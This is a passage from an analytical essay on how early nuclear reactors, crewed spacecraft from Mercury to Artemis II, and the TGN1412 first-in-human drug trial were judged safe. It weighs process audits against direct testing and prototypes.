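On 22 July 1954 the team pushed the reactor further, working from a control trailer half a mile away. Dietrich reports in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that they had expected an energy release of about 80 megawatt-seconds, enough to melt about 4% of the fuel plates. The reactor released about 135 megawatt-seconds, and most of the plates melted. The tank failed, and pieces of fuel landed 200 to 300 feet away. A history from the Idaho National Laboratory, which now runs the site, compares the force to three or four sticks of dynamite.

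Dietrich attributed the error to extrapolation from very few earlier tests with cool water. The energy release was close to the trend when the milder 1954 experiments were included. The explosion, however, was so far outside previous experience that Dietrich could not tell whether steam alone accounted for the damage.

In January 1961, a known but underappreciated hazard killed all three people at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho. During maintenance, someone lifted the central control rod too far, which caused a power surge. More than six years earlier, BORAX had demonstrated the consequences of suddenly removing a control rod.

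The SPERT project, also in Idaho, again studied when a power surge becomes an explosion. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes how engineers made the surges steeper step by step by shortening the "period", the time in which power multiplies by about 2.7. Surges with periods longer than about 8 milliseconds had done little more than bend fuel plates, whereas the BORAX reactor had blown apart at 2.6 milliseconds.

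Tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds melted up to about 3% of the core. The pressures matched predictions from gentler tests, and the engineers found no sign of a threshold ahead. The next test, on 5 November 1962, had a period of 3.2 milliseconds. The power surge again rose and died away as expected, but about 15 milliseconds after its peak, a sudden pulse of pressure demolished the core.

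Miller and colleagues concluded that the explosion had not occurred in any earlier test and was "in that sense not predictable". They thought trapped water had probably flashed into steam and scattered the molten fuel, which then reacted chemically with more water. But they had recognised before the test that melting fuel or a reaction between aluminium and water might create a threshold. They did not know where it was, and they had no warning from the run of results that fitted the curve.

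These tests provided product assurance that paper review could not. They confirmed that a runaway reactor could limit its own power, but showed that it might still explode. The evidence applied most directly to small reactors with aluminium fuel plates, and less directly to commercial stations, which used different fuel. The remote site mattered as much as the instruments, because few people would be in danger if the engineers were wrong.

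### Fermi 1

The hardest early licensing case began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a 100-megawatt fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Unlike most reactors, a fast breeder does not slow its neutrons. It turns ordinary uranium into plutonium fuel as it runs. This one, later called Fermi 1, was cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode on contact with water.

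Its main American predecessor was a small experimental breeder in Idaho. In November 1955, part of that reactor's core melted during a risky experiment after an operator used the slower of two shutdown methods. Analysts concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat and sped up the reaction. The company used the results to refine its own design.

In June 1956 the committee that Teller had chaired, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the AEC that it had no evidence the new reactor would be unsafe, but too little information to give assurance that it could run at this site without danger to the public. The committee asked for experiments on how heat affected the reaction, mock-ups of a melting core, and a gradual start-up. If these did not settle the matter, it wanted the AEC to turn its next experimental breeder into a true prototype.

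Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, gave a more general reason for a prototype. New technologies always produced "serious surprises which were not anticipated by the designers", Brooks wrote, and many arose from details that looked trivial. Experiments and theory could answer the questions people had already thought to ask, but the main purpose of a prototype was to reduce the surprises. Brooks belonged to the committee's more optimistic minority.

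The AEC's staff agreed that important information was missing, but expected the company to obtain it before the reactor ran. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. The company would need a separate licence to operate the reactor. The procedure was open to criticism even by the standards of the time, because the AEC tried to keep the committee's letter confidential and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had told Congress in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring a more open licensing process.

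Three trade unions challenged the permit. An appeals court sided with them in 1960, but in June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC by seven to two. The justices disagreed about when the AEC had to be satisfied that the reactor would be safe at its chosen site. The majority held that a definitive finding could wait until the operating licence, and that the company was building at its own risk. The dissenters feared that the AEC would find it very hard to refuse once the company had spent its money. This is a serious objection to any staged approval, because the later checks protect the public only if the regulator is willing to stop the project.

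Fermi 1 first ran in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising its power, fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded in the containment building, and the operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no significant radioactivity escaped outside. Investigators eventually found that a piece of zirconium plate had come loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium.

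Designers had added the plate as a safety feature. It was part of the lining of a cone under the core, which was meant to spread out molten fuel so that the fuel could not collect and restart the chain reaction. The advisory committee had specifically asked for assurance about this danger in 1956. The precaution against this listed hazard caused another that was not on the list, through the kind of minor detail that Brooks had described.

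A prototype might have helped, but only if it had contained the same plate and run long enough for the plate to break off. There is a stronger argument that the AEC should have required a more remote site, because Fermi 1 was in effect its own prototype and the AEC let the company build it within 30 miles of two cities. The reactor was at a small fraction of full power when the fuel melted, so raising the power in stages probably did more to limit the damage than a decade of expert review.

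### The emergency cooling dispute

By 1966, companies were ordering water-cooled reactors several times larger than Dresden. The AEC and its advisers realised that if one of these lost its coolant, the leftover heat could melt the core through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. Containment was supposed to protect the public if the core melted, but for the largest reactors it was no longer independent of that failure.

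The AEC therefore came to rely on emergency cooling systems, which flood the core with water after a pipe breaks. Nobody had tried one on a full-size reactor. In late 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested the idea on a small model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Escaping steam held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

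The AEC answered that the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove much. This was fair, but it raised what Downer calls the problem of relevance. If the model was too crude for a failed test to matter, a successful one could not have been evidence that the cooling systems worked. The other evidence came from computer calculations, which some of the AEC's own researchers doubted.

Public hearings began in January 1972 and took 125 days over a year and a half. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, questioned government and industry experts at length. In December 1973 the AEC issued a stricter rule. Calculations had to show that the fuel's cladding would stay below 2,200°F, and they had to include 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate. For the type of reactor in the Idaho tests, they also had to count as lost any water injected while steam was blocking its path.

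The AEC had made an unexpected finding a required assumption and added a margin for errors it could not identify. Tests on a small nuclear reactor in Idaho later suggested that the margin was generous, because the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. But those tests began in 1978, five years after the rule, when many large reactors were already running.

The AEC was also looking for a way to estimate overall risk. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a March 1972 meeting between the AEC's adviser Stephen Hanauer and Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor. Rasmussen's study, WASH-1400, became the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power stations, so the AEC had approved the first generation of commercial plants without one.

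### How much was process assurance?

Process assurance, in the narrow sense of checking a developer against established procedures, played a small part. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, told Congress in 1956 that it would be fruitless to write comprehensive standards before reactor types were proven. The AEC did not adopt its 18 general criteria for quality assurance in design, purchasing, construction and operation until 1970, well after Dresden, Indian Point and Fermi 1 had started up.

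Pressure vessels were an exception. Engineers had used boilers for more than 150 years, and after many explosions the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code for them in 1915. The society added a section on nuclear vessels in 1963. An inspector could therefore check a reactor vessel's welds against long-established rules, although no such rules existed for the behaviour of molten fuel.

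The AEC's review consisted mostly of experts criticising the designer's analysis. This was more a search for hazards than an audit, and it was useful. The committee identified real gaps in the case for Fermi 1, and the AEC's advisers recognised the threat to containment before an accident revealed it. But reviewers could only examine accidents that someone had thought of. The public's protection against other accidents came mainly from land around the reactor, steel and concrete barriers, and low power during start-up. That protection was also imperfect, because regulators needed a theory of accidents to decide how much to require.

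### The rule for designs without precedent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. Its main rule for unfamiliar designs, 10 CFR 50.43(e), covers reactors that differ significantly from water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or use passive or other innovative means to perform safety functions. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, gives the text as of May 2025.

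A developer can demonstrate each safety feature by analysis, tests, experience or a combination. It must then also show that the features do not interfere with one another unacceptably, and that it has enough data to check its safety calculations across normal operation, disturbances and "specified accident sequences". Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of conditions. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines a prototype as a plant similar to the intended design in all features and size, though it may have extra safety features. The NRC can impose special conditions on the prototype's site and operation during testing.

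Analysis and separate tests answer questions someone has specified. A prototype can also reveal faults nobody was looking for, and the extra restrictions limit the harm if it does. Because the rule accepts either option, a company can license a very unusual reactor without building a prototype. That may be reasonable when the individual features are well understood, but it gives less protection against unknown hazards.

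In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an additional licensing route that took effect on 29 April. According to the NRC's summary, the existing requirements were written mainly for water-cooled reactors, but Part 53 is meant for any technology. It is optional, and *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the older routes remain open. *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advises applicants to begin their probabilistic risk assessments and safety cases early because the new route relies on them.

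The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 kept a similar choice of evidence for designs without precedent: analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a mixture. It also required defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty, and did not allow a plant to rely solely on one safety feature, however robust. Defence in depth matters more for a first-of-a-kind reactor because a risk assessment includes only the scenarios that analysts have identified, and a new design has few failure records from which to estimate their probabilities.

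According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, a companion proposal would let applicants rely in some circumstances on earlier design approvals and testing by the Departments of Energy and War. This could resemble the airlines' use of technology that air forces had already flown for decades. The value of the government work will depend on how long the government reactors have run and how closely the commercial ones resemble them, because an approval alone adds no operating experience.

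The NRC is also rewriting many of its other rules. A presidential order directed it to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). One resulting NRC document cites an instruction to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Regulators now have decades of operation and several serious accidents to help them decide what is credible for water-cooled reactors, but for a design that has never run, they still have to rely largely on what experts can imagine, as the AEC did in 1960.

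## How were the first crewed spacecraft judged safe enough to fly?

Reactor regulators could protect the public from unforeseen accidents by keeping reactors away from people, but astronauts had to sit on top of the rocket. NASA therefore needed other substitutes for a track record. In Project Mercury, its first crewed programme, it relied heavily on uncrewed flights and on an escape system to pull the capsule away from a failing rocket.

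The rockets were converted missiles, and one of them, the Atlas, often failed. Engineers therefore fixed a tower with its own small rocket to the top of the capsule. If the missile failed, the tower would pull the capsule clear and parachutes would bring it down. Like the reactor committee's distance formula, this protection did not depend much on knowing what would go wrong. On 25 April 1961 an uncrewed Atlas failed to turn onto its course, and the safety officer destroyed it about 40 seconds after launch. The escape rocket pulled the capsule away, and NASA later flew it again.

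In another uncrewed test, on 21 November 1960, a Redstone missile rose about four inches, shut down and settled back on the pad. Two cables linking it to the ground had disconnected in the wrong order because one was too long, and for a fraction of a second stray current reached the relay meant to stop the engine at the end of its burn. The capsule's equipment responded as it would to a normal shutdown and released the escape tower, which flew off alone. The parachute system detected a low altitude and opened the main parachute. Because that parachute was carrying no weight, the system treated it as failed and opened the reserve.

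In January 1961 a chimpanzee called Ham flew on the next Redstone. Ham survived, but the engine produced too much thrust, and the capsule landed about 130 miles past its target. Wernher von Braun's rocket team insisted on one more uncrewed flight, which went well in March. Alan Shepard flew in May, three weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. NASA was willing to act on the result of Ham's flight, even though the extra test may have lost the United States the first human spaceflight.

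### Listing the ways a part can fail

NASA also searched for hazards on paper. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take one part at a time, list the ways it could fail, and work out the worst result of each failure. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an audit by outside experts, reproduces the analysis form for a strut in the Space Shuttle's main landing gear. Its main entries were roughly as follows.

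| Entry | What the engineers recorded |
|---|---|
| Function | Carries the landing load; hydraulic fluid absorbs the impact, and nitrogen pushes the strut back out |
| Failure mode | Structural failure |
| Worst effect | Probable loss of the vehicle |
| Criticality | 1 |
| Design | Can take a landing at 207,000 pounds, descending at 9.6 feet per second, without bending permanently |
| Test | Fatigue loads equivalent to the life of the gear, with a factor of four |
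| Inspection | Visual check for damage between flights, with closer examination of suspect areas |
| Failure history | A nut failed in drop tests, and engineers redesigned it in steel |

"Criticality 1" meant that the failure could cause loss of life or loss of the vehicle. Parts with a backup went into a separate class, 1R. The most serious failures went on a critical items list. NASA's design rules required a Shuttle system to remain safe after one failure. A single strut could not meet that requirement, so managers had to grant a waiver, and the last four rows gave the reasons for it.

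This method is good at finding single parts that need a backup but poor at finding harm that arises when every part works, because each line of the analysis begins with a part failing. In the Redstone test, the parachute system correctly detected that the altitude was low and that no weight hung from the parachute. To foresee what happened, analysts would have had to ask what the whole capsule would do if the engine stopped on the pad, and listing the ways an altitude sensor could fail would not have led them to that question.

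The method can also miss a failure's later effects. The National Research Council's committee examined a device that removed hydrogen from the Shuttle's water supply. NASA's analysis listed a weaker cooling system and less room for storing water as effects of the device's failure. It omitted a possible shutdown of the cooling equipment during descent, poor drinking water, and false readings of how much water was left. Analysts seldom followed a failure beyond its first effect on a neighbouring system. NASA separately analysed connections between the Shuttle's major sections, but all of this equipment was inside one section.

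### Why NASA stopped estimating risk

During the Apollo Moon-landing programme, NASA also tried to calculate the risk. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021), Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that the agency stopped because the results were alarming. He reports that one analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work.

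The National Research Council confirms that NASA decided against numerical probabilities early in Apollo and was still reluctant to use them in the 1980s, but says the reason was that NASA apparently had too little data on failures. Its committee learned of the decision from NASA staff about two decades later, so its explanation is not first-hand either. Both reasons could have mattered, since an administrator would find it hard to defend a frightening estimate based on little data.

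The 5% estimate was a bad prediction. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and everyone who flew came back. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more landings would have been about one in 10 million. Jones attributes the success to extraordinary efforts made after people understood the danger. If so, the estimate may have been useful even though it was wrong.

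Jones also attributes the Shuttle's design, which had no launch escape system and put the crew beside the boosters instead of above them, to the lack of risk estimates. That seems plausible as one cause, but the designers were also short of money and wanted a large payload. They could tell without a calculation that leaving out an escape system put the crew in more danger.

### The Apollo 1 fire

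On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown inside an Apollo capsule on the launch pad. The rocket beneath them had no fuel, so NASA did not class the test as hazardous. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, about three times the pressure planned for space. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and spread quickly through nylon netting and other materials. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure inside held it shut. All three men died before rescuers could open the hatch.

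NASA had considered fire in space, and its engineers knew that things burn fiercely in oxygen. But reviewers missed that the fire risk was greater in the ground test than in flight. NASA had run similar tests in Mercury and its successor, Gemini, without a fire. In September 1966, an executive at General Electric, a NASA contractor, warned the spacecraft's manager against taking too much comfort from that record. The fire was therefore an underappreciated hazard, at least for the people who received the warning.

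An audit against NASA's rules would probably have passed the test, because the rules classified tests as hazardous based on whether the rocket was fuelled. An auditor who questioned that criterion might have recognised the danger. A review in late 1965 was highly critical of the capsule's manufacturer, North American Aviation, but it was about delays and costs. NASA's historical collection notes that the agency's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not know about the review until after the fire.

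Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad. NASA also changed its management. George Low, who took over the spacecraft programme after the fire, later said some people doubted Apollo could have succeeded had the fire not happened.

### Apollo's tests and George Low's comparison with nuclear power

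In 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Low gave a talk comparing Apollo with nuclear power, which was published in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980). He said Apollo's designers expected parts to fail and tried to make the spacecraft tolerate failures, with backups wherever possible and simple connections between systems. Engineers tested sample parts beyond the loads expected in flight and tested every flight part under at least the worst expected conditions. Contractors had to report every failure, and Low remembered midnight calls about tests at distant factories.

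Flight crews and controllers spent most of their simulator time on emergencies. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 about 200,000 miles from Earth in 1970, the controllers had never practised that exact sequence. But they had practised each element of the return, and they brought the crew home. This is good evidence that preparing for known failures can help with an unforeseen one. The preparation worked because the astronauts and controllers understood the spacecraft well enough to improvise, and a record of completed training would not have proved that they did.

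Low was careful about applying these lessons to reactors, because Apollo had one customer and one chain of command, whereas many companies designed and ran nuclear plants. Low thought outside checks work only "as adjuncts to an already safety-conscious organization". As a former programme manager, Low had an obvious reason to prefer internal control. Apollo's record supports this opinion to some extent, but NASA's later record shows that insiders can miss a great deal.

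Even Apollo's ground tests missed faults that only a flight revealed. In April 1968, on the second uncrewed flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early. The first stopped because a fuel line vibrated until it broke. In ground tests, air had condensed on the very cold line and damped the vibration, but there was almost no air at the altitude where the engine fired in flight. The second stopped because someone had crossed two wires, so the command to shut down the first engine also closed a valve on the second.

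An inspector with a wiring diagram could have found the crossed wires. But the fuel line had passed its tests, so checking that the engineers had followed the test procedure would not have revealed its fault. NASA redesigned the line, tested it in a vacuum, and put three people on the next Saturn V instead of repeating the uncrewed flight. In doing so, it relied on its explanation of the earlier failures. That flight, Apollo 8, successfully orbited the Moon in December 1968. Lambright, in *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, treats the decision to fly it as one of three critical risk decisions in the agency's history.

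### A crew on the Shuttle's first flight

NASA went further with the Space Shuttle by putting a crew, John Young and Robert Crippen, on its first flight into space in April 1981. The designers had built the Shuttle around its pilots. Making it complete a mission and land by itself would have taken more time and money, and managers thought a crew could rescue the vehicle from problems that would destroy an automatic one. This argument has some force, since Neil Armstrong had steered the Apollo 11 lander past a field of boulders. But relying on the crew to save the vehicle put their lives at risk, which an uncrewed flight would not have done.

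Instead of that flight, NASA had wind-tunnel tests, engine firings, simulations, and 1977 glide tests from the back of a Boeing 747. It limited the first crew to two people and gave them ejection seats, which could help only at the lower speeds and altitudes near the start and end of a flight. Sixteen heat-resistant tiles came off during the mission. The pressure wave from the boosters' ignition was much stronger than expected and pushed a flap at the rear beyond its intended range. Young and Crippen landed safely, but nobody had known beforehand that the Shuttle would survive the tile loss and the pressure wave.

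In November 1988, the Soviet shuttle Buran orbited the Earth and landed with nobody on board, showing that a shuttle could be tested in orbit without a crew. One uncrewed flight would not necessarily have prevented the later American accidents. The first sign of the fault that destroyed Challenger, for example, appeared on the Shuttle's second flight. By the summer of 1982, after four flights, NASA was calling the Shuttle operational, and it soon stopped providing ejection seats.

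### Challenger and the 1988 audit

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Unusually cold weather had stiffened the rubber. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them and NASA went ahead.

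The hazard was on the critical items list. The National Research Council's committee reviewed the reasons NASA had recorded in December 1982 for accepting the booster. NASA cited ten flight motors without a failure, five flights without a leak, and 1,076 successful tests of joints on the Titan III, an earlier rocket. It did not mention how the Titan joint differed, or that hot gas had eroded O-rings on both the Titan and the Shuttle's second flight. Nobody updated the document when further damage appeared. Engineers had data suggesting that temperature mattered, but those responsible found the data inconclusive and left them out, so a manager reading the document would have seen no sign of a problem with cold weather.

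This is a strong case for process assurance. An auditor who compared the document with the inspection reports could have found the omission without learning anything new about rubber. Finding it would have been harder at the time than it seems in hindsight, because Challenger flew with 2,369 items in the two most critical classes. NASA gave them all equal formal weight, so the list did not direct an auditor to this joint.

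The committee spent 14 months examining how NASA handled hazards. It found that the agency's basic safety policies were complete but that the work often didn't match them. Broader hazard analyses were meant to test the reasons for accepting each critical item, but safety staff often copied those reasons from one form to another. Before each mission, they also produced a safety assessment that listed the hazards, stated whether engineers had controlled them, and recorded compliance with the required tasks. The committee concluded that these documents "essentially served as process assurance reports" and did not measure the risk.

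Other findings showed a lack of independence. The company that built the Shuttle orbiter also did the work of certifying it, and the company that wrote the flight software also ran the supposedly independent checks. Managers waived an average of two launch rules per launch, according to the National Research Council. An auditor could find all of these problems without knowing about any particular hazard. The problems are evidence that an organisation is poor at noticing bad news, but they don't identify the hazards it may be missing.

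NASA had meanwhile redone its failure analyses. Stricter counting rules and new findings almost doubled the number of items in the top two classes to 4,686. But the analyses had little effect on the 159 changes NASA required across the Shuttle before the next flight. Formal analyses were the recorded source of only one of 23 changes to the main engines and four of 48 to the orbiter. Most of the rest addressed concerns engineers had held for years, often because of something they had seen in flight.

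NASA replied that failure analysis is mainly a design tool, and that finding few new problems confirmed the original design. The committee accepted this, but thought it meant NASA had overestimated the exercise's importance. The counts may also understate the method's value, because NASA chose most of the changes before the new analyses were finished. Still, the larger problem before Challenger seems to have been that managers did not act on what engineers already knew. The committee recommended independently evaluating each reason for accepting a critical item, and estimating risks numerically so that managers could concentrate on the worst ones.

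### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA discounted another warning. Insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the Shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had struck earlier Shuttles many times. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to tolerate these strikes without enough engineering justification, and had relied on past success instead of testing. During Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. After the accident, investigators ran the kind of test NASA could have run years earlier. They fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

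An auditor who relied on NASA's first briefings would have been badly misled. The briefings described a vigorous safety organisation in which any employee could stop work over a hint of trouble, and the board expected to find one. Interviews and records showed instead that safety staff often accepted serious risks without analysis, and that their offices still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

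Outside reviewers had reached mixed conclusions about the Shuttle before the accident. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo fire, concluded that handing much of the work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, another team warned that NASA was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. The warning accurately described the foam problem, and it came from the kind of review that process auditors perform, but NASA did not correct the habit in time. In 2002 a further group suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for launch, which might have helped more than another report.

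Challenger and Columbia are the best evidence in this history that audits can prevent disasters, because in both cases the crucial information was already in NASA's files. An auditor would have needed the expertise to challenge the engineering, access to the original data, and the authority to delay a launch, since checking that each waiver had the right signatures would have achieved very little.

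### Orion's heat shield

For Artemis, its current lunar programme, NASA returned to putting the capsule on top of the rocket with an escape system, and to flying without a crew first. The capsule, Orion, has a heat shield made of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. Apollo also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb with hundreds of thousands of cells. For the uncrewed Artemis I mission around the Moon in late 2022, NASA switched to large blocks, a new way of building with a material that had a long record.

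Orion landed safely after Artemis I, but charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. The flight also revealed faults in the power system and unexpected damage to three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to the section behind it. SpaceNews attributes the bolt damage to a mismatch in a thermal model. NASA's inspector general judged that these problems posed significant risks to a future crew (NASA OIG, 2024). NASA maintained that astronauts on Artemis I would have been safe, since the cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. Both judgments can be true, because the next flight's heat shield might have cracked in a more dangerous place.

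In December 2024 NASA explained the damage. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of it, and come in again. Between the dips, the heating eased but gas kept forming inside the Avcoat. The blocks were not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked them. Engineers had tried to reproduce this kind of entry on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. The extra heat formed a porous char that released the gas, so the seemingly more severe test did not reveal the hazard.

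An auditor reviewing those tests beforehand would have found a serious programme carried out by qualified people. A very good auditor might have noticed the difference in heating rates and asked whether it mattered. The natural answer, that a shield that survives more heat will also survive less heat, was reasonable but wrong. This is much like Downer's epistemic accidents, except that NASA had chosen to fly without a crew.

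Process evidence became more useful once the hazard was known. Engineers ran 121 further tests and examined about 200 samples of the shield. The few areas that were porous from the start had not cracked, which strongly supported the explanation. An independent team spent three months checking the investigation and agreed on the cause. They could check a specific claim against physical evidence, which no reviewer could have done before the flight.

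NASA still had to decide what to do about Artemis II, whose shield was already built and had the same weakness. The agency kept the shield and changed the entry path to shorten the flight through the atmosphere. It did not test another capsule in a real re-entry first, as National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* notes. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, held a last review with outside experts in January 2026 and expressed full confidence. As with Apollo 8, the crew's safety depended on the explanation being right. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* quotes Amit Kshatriya, the agency's associate administrator, as saying the day before re-entry that the astronauts would "put their lives behind that confidence".

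The four Artemis II astronauts splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. First inspections found far less damage to the heat shield than on Artemis I, consistent with the ground tests done after that flight (NASA, 2026). In October, after a fuller review, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. Engineers counted nine places where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

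This is better evidence than an ordinary safe landing because engineers had predicted what the new path would change and why, but it is still only one flight. Artemis III, planned for 2027, will use a more porous version of Avcoat, which should address the cause of the cracking. But that shield will differ from both shields that have returned from the Moon, so NASA will again have to judge how much of their record applies.

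## What protects the first people to take a new drug?

NASA could fly a capsule empty before it risked a crew. A drug developer's closest equivalent is an animal test, but animals may react quite differently from people. The first person to take a new drug is often a healthy volunteer in a phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of human testing, who is paid but gets no medical benefit.

Process assurance comes from three sets of rules. The OECD describes good laboratory practice as a "managerial quality control system" for planning, performing, recording and reporting safety studies. Good manufacturing practice covers how a company makes the drug and checks each batch. Good clinical practice covers how investigators run a trial, including consent, record-keeping and medical care. Inspectors can check most of this without knowing what the drug does in the body.

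Product assurance comes from data on the drug itself. Toxicologists give animals increasing doses to find the highest one that does no harm, and other scientists measure the drug's effects on its target and on cells in a dish. The developer uses these results to choose a first human dose, then raises it from one small group of volunteers to the next.

Good laboratory practice gives a regulator reason to believe that the test monkeys received the stated dose and that the results include every monkey that got sick, but it doesn't show that people will react to the drug as the monkeys did.

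Sir Colin Dollery, who co-chaired an industry task force on early trials, said in 2006 that tens of thousands of them had taken place without a major incident, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I* (2006). Outsiders could not easily check that claim. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommended that the British regulator publish annual figures on serious reactions in such trials. Even an excellent record is weaker evidence about the safety of a drug that works in a new way, as TGN1412 did.

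### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero was developing the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It targeted CD28, a protein on the surface of T cells, which are white blood cells that direct the immune response. A T cell normally becomes active only after its main receptor recognises a foreign substance and CD28 supplies a second signal. TGN1412 could activate the cell through CD28 alone.

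TeGenero expected, based on experiments on rodents, that the antibody would act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. The Royal Statistical Society's working party found this expectation surprising, since most T cells carry CD28, and suggested that the failure to investigate it properly may have been the root cause of what followed.

TGN1412 bound poorly to rodent CD28, so TeGenero tested its safety in monkeys. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that cynomolgus monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Their T cells multiplied, as intended. Levels of some cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation, rose moderately, but the animals showed no sign of illness. TeGenero set the first human dose at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the dose given to the monkeys.

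On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel ran the first trial of TGN1412 on eight healthy men in a rented unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and gave them at ten-minute intervals.

The doctors who later treated the six men describe their illness in Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by back pain, vomiting and fever. Within an hour, the typical blood level of one inflammatory cytokine had risen about 600-fold. Between 12 and 16 hours after infusion the men became critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal clotting throughout the body. All six survived. The two worst affected needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days,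 and tissue died on one man's fingers and toes.

Staff gave the drug at ten-minute intervals, so everyone, or almost everyone, had received it before the first man could have become seriously unwell. Brown (2018), in *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, reports the first headache within 20 minutes, which would have left time to stop dosing. The treating doctors, whose timings are probably more reliable, recorded no severe headache before 50 minutes.

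Brown also recounts the explanation that researchers proposed in 2010. Effector memory T cells, which remain in the body after an infection and can quickly release inflammatory cytokines, carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. TeGenero had correctly found that the antibody bound to monkey CD28 much as it did to human CD28, but the two species did not carry the protein on all the same cells. The evidence comes from cells in a laboratory, but the cytokines they released largely matched those in the volunteers. Hale (2024), in *Living in LALA land*, argues that scientists also underestimated the other end of the antibody, which attaches to receptors on other immune cells.

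### What the approvers asked

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, had approved the trial in January 2006. The Royal Statistical Society's working party found that the agency's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next, or the delay in getting blood results. The assessor described the balance of benefit and risk as favourable.

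A local ethics committee asked how Parexel had calculated the payment and whether it would screen for tuberculosis and HIV. It also asked for an immunologist's opinion. One reply, on TeGenero's headed paper, rated the risk of a harmful release of cytokines as low but did not exclude it, and said that cytokine levels would be closely monitored. The committee approved the trial without asking how staff would treat such a reaction.

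The promised monitoring helped little. Under the protocol, an outside laboratory analysed the blood eight hours after infusion, so the doctors did not have the results as the men deteriorated. The doctors first gave steroids about five and a half hours after infusion.

The cytokine reaction was therefore an underappreciated hazard, although nobody knew about the difference in memory cells that made it so severe. Even without knowing this, a reviewer could have asked whether staff would see any reaction in the first man before treating the second.

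### Two investigations

The MHRA investigated first and published its final report in May 2006. Laboratories had tested antibody from the same batch and found no contamination. The agency found no error in manufacture, dilution or dosing. In a statement reproduced in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*, it gave the most likely cause as "an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans" and described the earlier testing as apparently adequate.

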